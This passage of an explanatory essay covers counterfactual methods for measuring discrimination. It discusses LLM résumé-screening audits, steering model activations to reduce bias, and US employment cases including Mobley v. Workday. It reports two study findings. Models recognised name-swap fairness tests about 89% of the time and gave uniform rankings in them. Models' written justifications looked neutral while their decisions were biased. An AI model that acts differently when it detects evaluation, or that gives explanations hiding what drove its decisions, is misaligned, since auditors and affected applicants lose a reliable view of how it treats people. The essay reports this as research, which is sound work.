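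White men without degrees received the lowest average rating, 92.71, and Black women with degrees scored 3.66 points higher. On average, being Black raised the rating by 1.14 points, being a woman by 0.37 and having a degree by 2.13. These add up to 3.64, almost the whole gap, so there is little sign of an extra penalty for the combination of being white, male and without a degree. More than half of the gap comes from the degree, which an employer might consider a legitimate qualification.

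All 18 models in the hiring test rated Black applicants higher on average, and 17 rated women higher, though the difference between the sexes was statistically significant in only eight. Whether such differences would affect an applicant's chances depends on how an employer uses the ratings. An employer who interviews everyone rated above 90 might interview both groups, while one who interviews only the top few could reject many more white men.

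The result also averages over versions of one invented applicant, and half of each group has a degree. It therefore leaves out the effect of race or sex on whether someone has a degree or eight years of experience. The ETT for Black applicants could be negative even though the models rate them higher than white applicants with the same description.

### Names and descriptive words

Men and women may also describe themselves differently. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (November 2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues varied both names and descriptions. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same. Women's versions had words such as "empathetic" and men's had words such as "decisive". Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) estimated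 a suitable salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert trained in fairness.

In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% lower for the women's versions. Differences by race varied much more between models. When tested on a sample of résumés, the models correctly identified the intended group for only 8% of the white versions and 48% of the Native American ones, which makes the racial comparisons harder to interpret.

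Keita and colleagues separated the effect of names from the effect of wording by swapping the descriptions between the men's and women's versions of 300 résumés. The table shows the effects on women's salaries when the models acted as ordinary recruiters.

| Model | Woman's name, title and pronouns | Stereotypically female wording | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.41% (not significant) | −1.03% | −0.62% |
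| DeepSeek | −1.47% | −1.03% | −2.50% |
| Llama | −1.33% | −2.34% | −3.67% |
| Mistral | −1.19% | −2.48% | −3.67% |

If women use different words because they are women, wording is a mediator. The first column of percentages is then the direct effect of the name, and the second is an indirect effect. The last column is nearer to an ETT than an ordinary name swap, but the size of the indirect effect depends on words the researchers chose. They took the descriptions from stereotyped lists generated by a language model and did not test the lists on human readers. Real men and women might differ less in how they write.

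Wording can also affect decisions when it has nothing to do with sex. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested 102 invented candidates in 17 occupations and found that rewriting their résumés without changing the evidence of competence reversed a large fraction of decisions. Even the models that were best at recognising strong candidates had this problem. An auditor who changes the wording along with the name therefore needs a comparison in which only the wording changes.

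### When the model recognises the test

The form of the question can also affect the result. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models on appeals for charitable aid. The models favored minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalized some groups when ranking them side by side. Disparities were several times larger when Lukk disguised the purpose of the test.

In September 2026, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran) tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. The models had to rate single applications, make yes-or-no decisions, or rank four applications at once.

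The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned tests showed a significant effect of race or sex after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the difference in acceptance rates for Black names was −0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. With additional data, the researchers could also rule out a hiring penalty for Black names as large as the biggest ranking penalty Lukk found for any group, but they could not rule out a penalty that large in lending or triage.

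In the sample, being listed first among the applications improved an applicant's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or sex. The difference between these two effects could be due to chance. Because position affects rank, however, an auditor who always listed one group first could mistake the effect of position for discrimination.

The models ranked the four applications equally every time when they differed only in names signalling different races, but also when they differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. When asked in a separate session what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time in both cases. A tie in such a test therefore does not show whether a model would treat race as irrelevant among applicants with different qualifications. Vohra and Ravikiran instead relied on rankings of applications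 that also varied in quality, which the models identified as a test only 2% of the time.

They also found a spurious gap in one of their own experiments. Reworded instructions seemed to produce a difference of −0.32 against Black names, but a scheduling error had put Black names on weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications averaged 2.96 out of 5, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording was −0.01.

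The four audits from June to December 2026 differ in the models' inputs and decision tasks.

| Audit | Signal of race or sex | Outcome | Black applicants | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, June | name | interview, yes or no | −2.12 points in the 2023 model, otherwise about 0 to +3.01 | −1.92 points in the 2023 model, otherwise about 0 to +5.80 |
| Vohra and Ravikiran, September | name | rating, decision and rank | no significant effect | no significant effect |
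| Chupilkin, October | explicit statement | rating out of 100 | +1.14 points | +0.37 points |
| Keita and colleagues, November | name, pronouns, affiliations and wording | salary estimate | varies by model | −0.98% to −2.82% |

In the June audit, no model from 2024 onward significantly penalized Black names when deciding on interviews, and the September and October results do not contradict this. The results for women conflict more. A DeepSeek model favored women for interviews in June, while a DeepSeek model in the November experiment gave them lower salary estimates. The two may be different versions, but a single model could also show both patterns.

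Both the June and September audits tested Qwen3.5-397B, which allows a more direct comparison. Black names raised its acceptance rate by 1.04 points in June, but in September they raised its hiring ratings by only 0.03 standard deviations, which was not significant. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the résumés, the questions, other details of the tests or chance.

### Attempts to remove the effect

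Gaebler and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, instructing the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, but the disparities persisted. In the November experiment, giving models the role of an expert with fairness training widened the salary gap in some and narrowed it in others.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that warning a model against bias can appear to work in a simple test and fail in a more realistic one. They added details such as a company's name, location and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black and female candidates, even though every prompt included a warning against bias. The justifications in the models' written reasoning were neutral and did not reveal the effect.

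Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names from real applicants' résumés barely changed the relative rates at which GPT-3.5 selected different groups. They could still predict race and sex quite accurately from the remaining text. Karvonen and Marks showed that a single clue can be enough to produce bias. They added an affiliation with one of two historically Black colleges or two mostly white ones of similar standing to anonymous résumés, and the models' decisions differed.

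Karvonen and Marks therefore changed how the model processes race and sex internally. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people separately, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction associated with race. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations along this direction to the midpoint between the two groups. They did the same for sex. This reduced the gaps, including those due to college affiliations, to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by anywhere from less than 0.5% to 3.7%, depending on the model.

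The method requires access to the model's internal activations, which an employer using a commercial service may not have. It also cannot change what applicants have done. In the callback example, a screener that treated everyone as white would remove the 2.67-point loss due to names, but Black applicants would still lose 0.69 points because race had left some of them with weaker résumés.

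## What courts ask, and whether a person could have had another race or sex

American judges ask a question close to the one that a name-swapping audit answers. Cathy Carson, who is white, lost her job at Bethlehem Steel and sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (1996), the Seventh Circuit said that the central question in any such case is whether the employer would have taken the same action if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had remained the same".

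### One plaintiff or a whole group

The judges give the example of an employer that keeps black workers only if they rank in the top quarter of its staff, but keeps white workers who rank in the top half. It dismisses a black employee at the 60th percentile but keeps white employees with the same ranking. This is discrimination even if the employer later hires another black worker, because the law protects individuals rather than classes.

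Suppose this employer has 100 black workers: 15 rank in the top quarter, 20 in the second quarter and 65 in the bottom half. It keeps 15 of them. If they had been white with the same rankings, it would have kept 35, so their ETT is 15% − 35% = −20 points. The 20 workers in the second quarter lost their jobs because of their race, and each would win under the court's test. The 65 in the bottom half would lose, because the employer would have dismissed them anyway.

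An ETT therefore cannot settle one person's case. Race made the difference for 20 of the 85 dismissed workers, or 24%, which falls short of the usual civil standard that a claim be more likely true than not. The plaintiff's own ranking would show whether race made the difference in that case. A favorable average is no defence either. In the example with 24 applicants, the women did slightly better on average than they would have as men, but applicant 3 lost a job because she was a woman.

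Title VII also covers some cases that fail the court's test. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) point out that the statute forbids decisions in which race or sex was a "motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated them. An employer can therefore break the law even if it would have made the same decision about a person of another race. For this reason, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to Pearl's view that the direct effect of sex captures what Title VII prohibits.

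### What "everything else" includes

"Everything else had remained the same" suggests a direct effect, because it compares the plaintiff with someone who has the same qualifications. The full ETT would also change any qualifications that race or sex had influenced. Rahmattalabi and Xiang explain why the law does not include those indirect effects. If earlier discrimination left some applicants with less education, an employer who hires by education for legitimate business reasons, without regard to race, is not liable for the result. If an employer tried to correct for the earlier discrimination, the other applicants might even sue.

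But the employer may have caused some of the plaintiff's characteristics. In the court's illustration, the rankings come from supervisors' evaluations. Suppose the supervisors marked black workers down, and 10 of the 65 lowest-ranked workers would have reached the second quarter if they had been white. Holding the rankings fixed still gives an effect of −20 points, but the employer's total effect on these workers is 15% − 45% = −30 points.

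The wording matters even more in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), which concerned employers who had allegedly fired people simply for being gay or transgender. The Court applied a "but-for" test, in which judges "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An outcome can have several but-for causes, so an employer cannot avoid liability by citing another. The Court concluded that firing someone for being gay or transgender is discrimination because of sex.

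In *Bostock and Conceptual Causation*, Krishnamurthi and Salib explain that the majority changed Gerald Bostock's sex but kept his attraction to men fixed. This gives a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would not have fired. Justice Alito's dissent instead treats sexual orientation as a characteristic separate from sex. If Bostock's being gay stays fixed, changing his sex gives a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

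The two readings differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. An employer has 100 male workers, 95 attracted to women and 5 to men. It fires all gay workers of either sex, so it keeps the 95 men attracted to women.

| What stays fixed when the men's sex changes | Men who would keep their jobs as women | Effect of being male, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Which sex each is attracted to | 5 | +90 |
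| Whether each is gay or straight | 95 | 0 |

Both figures are direct effects on the treated, calculated from the same facts, but neither describes the wrong well. The first counts 95 straight men as having benefited from being male, because they would have lost their jobs as women attracted to women. The Court's reasoning concerns the five men the employer fired, each of whom would have kept his job under the first reading. It is no defence that the employer treats gay women just as badly. If the 100 men had been female from birth, most of them would presumably have been attracted to men, and the full ETT would be close to zero.

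A judge therefore has to decide which facts about the plaintiff to hold fixed before the test can give an answer. That choice depends on what the law is meant to prevent and can't be derived from the counterfactual itself.

### Comparators

A plaintiff cannot observe what would have happened to her as a member of another group, so she often points to a comparator, a similar colleague of another race or sex whom the employer treated better. This is matching with a single pair, and the plaintiff has to argue that the employer would have treated her as it treated the colleague if she had been of the colleague's race or sex.

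Carson compared herself with a black co-worker. Bethlehem Steel said that she was a mediocre employee who could not get along with her colleagues, and that it had let her go to restore harmony. Carson agreed that someone had to leave but thought the co-worker was more to blame. The judges ruled against her, saying that federal courts decide only whether the real reason was race, not whether an employer made a sound choice.

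A case summary from the Illinois State Bar Association describes a firefighter who was demoted from District Chief to Deputy. The firefighter's claim failed partly because the colleagues used for comparison had different work histories. Also, five of the eight relevant demotions were of people who were not African-American.

Some poor matches are acceptable in a statistical study if their errors cancel out over thousands of pairs. A plaintiff may have only one or two colleagues to use as comparisons, and a small workplace may have no one similar enough. *Carson* therefore allows any evidence strong enough to show that the decision rested on a forbidden ground. The race of the plaintiff's replacement may help show this, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

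### Disparate impact and *Mobley v. Workday*

Plaintiffs can sue over a practice that does not mention race, sex or age but excludes one group more than others. They then don't have to show how they would have been treated if they had belonged to another group. Under this theory, called disparate impact, they also need not prove that anyone intended to discriminate. According to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the plaintiff must show a significant disparity that harms a protected group, a specific practice, and a causal link between the two.

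The cause in the third requirement is the practice, not the attribute. Suppose that a company's screening software gives interviews to 12% of applicants over forty and 20% of younger ones, and that without it the rates would have been 15% and 18%. The software widens the gap from 3 points to 8. To find this out, the company only has to imagine or try a different procedure, without imagining a 55-year-old applicant as a 35-year-old.

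A disparate impact inquiry starts from raw selection rates because it concerns how a practice affects the groups as they are, with the education and experience they have. A degree requirement can have a disparate impact whether the difference in degrees is an effect of the attribute or only associated with it, so the indirect effect and the spurious gap both count. The employer can then defend the practice, for example as necessary for the job. Berkeley's raw gap of −9.6 points could have led to such an inquiry even though the direct effect was about zero. A system with the teacher example's numbers would show no disparity between the two groups, despite an ETT of +2.85 points.

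The leading case about automated hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*, which a federal court in California has not yet decided. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, sued Workday, which sells recruiting software, in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and that all of them rejected him, some within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs argue could have signaled his race. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools assess qualifications and its customers make the decisions.

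Judge Rita Lin rejected the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed applicants aged forty and over to join in a single age claim. Workday argued that their qualifications and rejection rates were too different for a single case. Lin answered that their alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, and that the question of whether the system disadvantages older people has the same answer for all of them. The question in *Carson*, however, could have a different answer for each applicant.

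Lin's rulings since then have been mixed. In March 2026, HR Dive reported, she held that the federal age law allows job applicants, not only employees, to bring disparate-impact claims. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused in July to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately. In June she allowed claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, which HR Dive says alleges screening based on patterns of medical leave. She also dismissed a race claim by a plaintiff named Rowe, but only because Rowe had not asked permission to add it, according to the law firm Duane Morris.

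The plaintiffs asked in September for permission to represent much larger classes of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's November 10 response, in which the company also asks Lin to break up the age group that more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of them. It also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyze age because the expert's data did not include it. The hearing on both requests is March 9, 2027.

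If Workday is right about the data, the plaintiffs lack even the simplest quantity, the selection rates of older and younger applicants. Workday's own bias tests might help, but Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge ruled in May that attorney-client privilege protects those tests.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison suits the third requirement because it varies the software and keeps the applicants the same, but it is weak evidence. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and received more than 27 million offers, or about 8%. A feature that cut an older applicant's chances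 from 8% to 5% would do serious harm, yet most applications to both kinds of employer would still fail. The employers that use the feature may also be more or less selective than the others.

### No causation without manipulation

The ETT and the test in *Carson* both rely on the assumption that the same person could have had another race or sex. In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), the statistician Paul Holland objected to causal claims of this kind. The slogan he coined with Donald Rubin, "no causation without manipulation", means that something can be a cause only if it could, at least in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. Coaching can be a cause of a student's exam result because someone could have withheld it, but her sex is an attribute that no experimenter could have changed. On this view, Ŷ_a0 is undefined for a woman, so more data or better methods would not help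 to estimate it.

A second objection concerns what race and sex are. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a law professor and sociologist, argues that the usual counterfactual treats race as a trait that can be switched in one person while everything else stays the same. Skin color matters to employers because of a history and a set of social relations that make it a sign of status. Switching it alone might make sense if race were only skin color, but if a researcher holds the history and social relations fixed, the trait that remains is not what people mean by race.

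Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend the argument to sex and to causal graphs. They focus on modularity, the assumption that each arrow on a graph stands for a separate mechanism, so that changing one leaves the others intact. For Berkeley, the graph amounts to two equations:

department = f(sex)

admission = g(sex, department).

To find the direct effect, a researcher changes sex in the second equation and keeps the department the same. This assumes that sex is distinct from its connection with certain departments.

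They argue that the connection is partly constitutive. A cause comes before its effect, as when a thrown stone breaks a window. A constitutive fact is part of what makes something the kind of thing it is. August, for example, is part of summer in the northern hemisphere rather than a cause of it. Likewise, belief in the pope's authority is part of being Catholic rather than an effect of some separate property of being Catholic. A modular graph would imply that "Catholic" kept its meaning and its other effects even if all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass and went to a synagogue on Saturdays.

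In their view, the association of mathematics with men is similarly part of what it now means to be a man or a woman. This is a claim about the categories, so it allows that a woman can choose mathematics, just as a Catholic can doubt the pope. The association remains part of the meaning of sex even when department is held fixed for individual applicants, so the result is not the effect of sex alone. They propose diagrams of what constitutes a social group, which people could then use to argue about which treatment of the group is wrong.

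The objection is most serious for direct effects. At Berkeley, the full ETT for women in the six largest departments is the raw gap of about −14 percentage points, which can be calculated without separating sex from department choice. Someone persuaded by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could accept that number but would describe it as a difference in how admissions treated two social groups, not as the effect of a trait. The direct effect, which is about zero, depends on the separation that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

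*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) examines which theory of race could support a counterfactual in which a person has another race. If race is biological, a modeler can imagine changing a physical trait, but this theory is scientifically outdated. Sceptics hold that races do not exist, which leaves nothing to change. Social constructivists hold that history and power created racial categories. Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that such a category can vary separately from the injustice that gives the concept its purpose.

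That last step seems too quick. Citizenship is also a product of law and history, but it makes sense to ask whether an employer would have hired an applicant if they had been a citizen. In that hypothetical, the legal system that creates the category stays the same and one person's position in it changes. Race is harder because a person's position involves many things at once, including ancestry, appearance, upbringing and how other people classify them.

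In another argument, Kasirzadeh and Smart imagine an applicant named Nora and the claim that she would have been admitted if she had not been Latina. Philosophers often judge such a claim by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours in which Nora is not Latina. But one such world might keep her school record the same and another her family's income, and the claim may be true in only one of them. Kasirzadeh and Smart therefore ask modelers to state what they take race to be, what they keep fixed, and why.

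### From birth, at school or on the form

The same ambiguity affects "had she been a man". Suppose 100 women apply to an engineering company and 20 of them have technical degrees. The company accepts 50% of men with such degrees and 20% of men without them. For women, the rates are 45% and 15%, so it accepts 9 + 12 = 21 of the 100. How many of these women would have had technical degrees as men depends on when the imagined change takes place.

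| When the change happens | Women who would have a technical degree | Acceptance rate as men | Women's ETT in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the application form | 20 | 26% | −5 |
| At the start of secondary school | 30 | 29% | −8 |
| At birth | 50 | 35% | −14 |

If v stands for the version of the change, there is a separate ETT for each:

ETT_v = P(Ŷ=1 | a1) − P(Ŷ_a0,v=1 | a1).

The first term is the same every time, because consistency applies to what actually happened to the women. The second use of consistency is harder to justify, because it fills in the missing rate from the records of men who have been male since birth. Their acceptance rates can be used for a woman whose form says "man" only if the company would treat her as it treats them. This is plausible if the company reads only the form, but less so if it also interviews her. Rahmattalabi and Xiang include this requirement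 in their definition of consistency, which rules out different "flavors" of the same treatment. If the data don't distinguish between the versions, the estimate is an average of several effects.

Supposing that a person had been of another race or sex from birth raises a further problem about identity. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a person could not have had different parents, and being born another race would usually require different parents. On a strict reading of his argument, a person could not have had another sex either, because sex depends on which sperm fertilised the egg.

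For a group average, whether a person could have belonged to another group matters less for sex than for race. Birth sex is close to random, so if there is no selection into the sample, men's outcomes can show how women would have fared on average as men, whether or not any particular woman could have been a man. Race is not random in this way, because children inherit their ancestry along with their parents' neighborhood and wealth.

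### Changing what the employer perceives

James Greiner and Donald Rubin avoid these problems in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011) by defining the treatment as a decision-maker's perception of someone's race or sex, rather than the person's actual race or sex. An experimenter can change that perception by changing the name on a résumé, so the treatment satisfies Holland's principle, which Rubin had helped to formulate.

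Under their definition, the "treated" are now the people whom the employer perceived as women, and the ETT leaves out any effect of sex on their earlier lives. This changes the ETT in the engineering example from −14 points to −5. The definition suits *Carson*, where the question was what one employer did, but not a complaint about women's chances in general.

Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that perception does not settle what race is, because people do not share a single idea of it. A recruiter who reads the name Lakisha may think of race, class and neighborhood together. The audit still measures the effect of that name on that recruiter, which may be all a court needs, but it cannot show which of the recruiter's associations caused the effect.

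The approach fits software less well because a classifier has inputs rather than beliefs about applicants. As in the COMPAS discussion, a program that does not receive the attribute passes automatically.

### Choosing a time and a signal

Rahmattalabi and Xiang build on Greiner and Rubin by asking researchers to state when the change in perceived race happens and which signal, such as a name or a postcode, conveys it. The change can then affect anything that happens after it. Their method predicts how each later step would have turned out under the other perceived race, then uses those predictions to work out the final decision.

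They tried this on American records of police stops, which state whether officers searched the driver, found contraband or made an arrest. If the change happens before the search, being perceived as Black rather than white raises the chance of a search by 5.5 points and the chance of an arrest by 8.2. If it happens only at the arrest stage, the effect on arrests is 3.9 points. More than half of the estimated effect disappears because the second comparison treats the search as background. (These are total effects, averaged over all drivers, and the ETT for Black drivers could be different.)

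Choosing a later time lets a researcher treat more of the recorded facts as background and adjust for them, which makes hidden confounding less likely. But the estimate then misses any earlier discrimination. Even the 8.2-point estimate includes only people the police had already stopped, so it leaves out bias in the stops.

Specifying the time and the signal answers the objection that the counterfactual is vague. There are then many ETTs instead of one, each with a definite meaning. Which one measures unfairness is still a moral or legal question about how far back the decision-maker's responsibility goes.

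### Race as a bundle

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, accept that race is not a single trait and base a research method on treating it as a bundle of components, such as skin color, dialect, neighborhood and social status. Nobody can change the whole bundle, but an experimenter can change the dialect in a recording, and a housing program can move a family to another neighborhood. Researchers can also compare people within one racial group who differ in one component.

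The result is the effect of one component on the people who have it. The effects of different components need not add up to an effect of race. Suppose a Black-sounding name alone lowers an applicant's chance of an interview by 2 percentage points, an address in a mostly Black neighborhood alone lowers it by 1, and the two together lower it by 5. For applicants with both, changing only the name would raise the chance by 4 points and changing only the address would raise it by 3. These gains add up to 7 points, but changing both would raise the chance by only 5.

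Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument may explain such interactions. A dialect may put off an employer because it is associated with Black speakers, and in a society without that association the same dialect might have no effect. Component effects are still useful, because a school, a housing authority or an employer can often act on one component. But these effects describe how components work in today's society, not what each would do on its own.

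### Letting the model define the counterfactual

Pearl rejects Holland's principle altogether. On his view, an intervention is an operation on a causal model, so the model's equations give "had she been a man" its meaning. The moon causes tides even though no experimenter can remove it. Likewise, a counterfactual about sex can be true or false even if no one can change a person's sex. Heckman and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright had questioned whether mechanisms can always change independently. Cartwright's example was a carburetor, in which changing one part alters how the others work. Pearl replied that a researcher can reason about changing one mechanism without having a physical tool for changing it.

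Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the problem with social categories is not the lack of a tool for intervening on them. Removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves hydroxide, and calculations about water no longer apply. Similarly, removing the social patterns from a category may leave something whose effects nobody knows.

Pearl's approach keeps the full ETT, including effects through education and work history. The objection about water is weak against this approach when the question concerns one person or one employer's applicants, because changing their sex would leave society's categories as they are. The objection is stronger when a researcher sets a whole population's attribute to one value, as the total effect does, because "man" could hardly mean what it means now if everyone were a man.

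With this approach, the answer also depends on the model. Researchers specify which version of the change they mean by writing the equations, and two people can write different equations for the same records. The ETTs of zero and +22.5 points from the COMPAS records came from two such models. Both counterfactuals are well defined, and choosing between them requires evidence about how police and courts treat people of different races.
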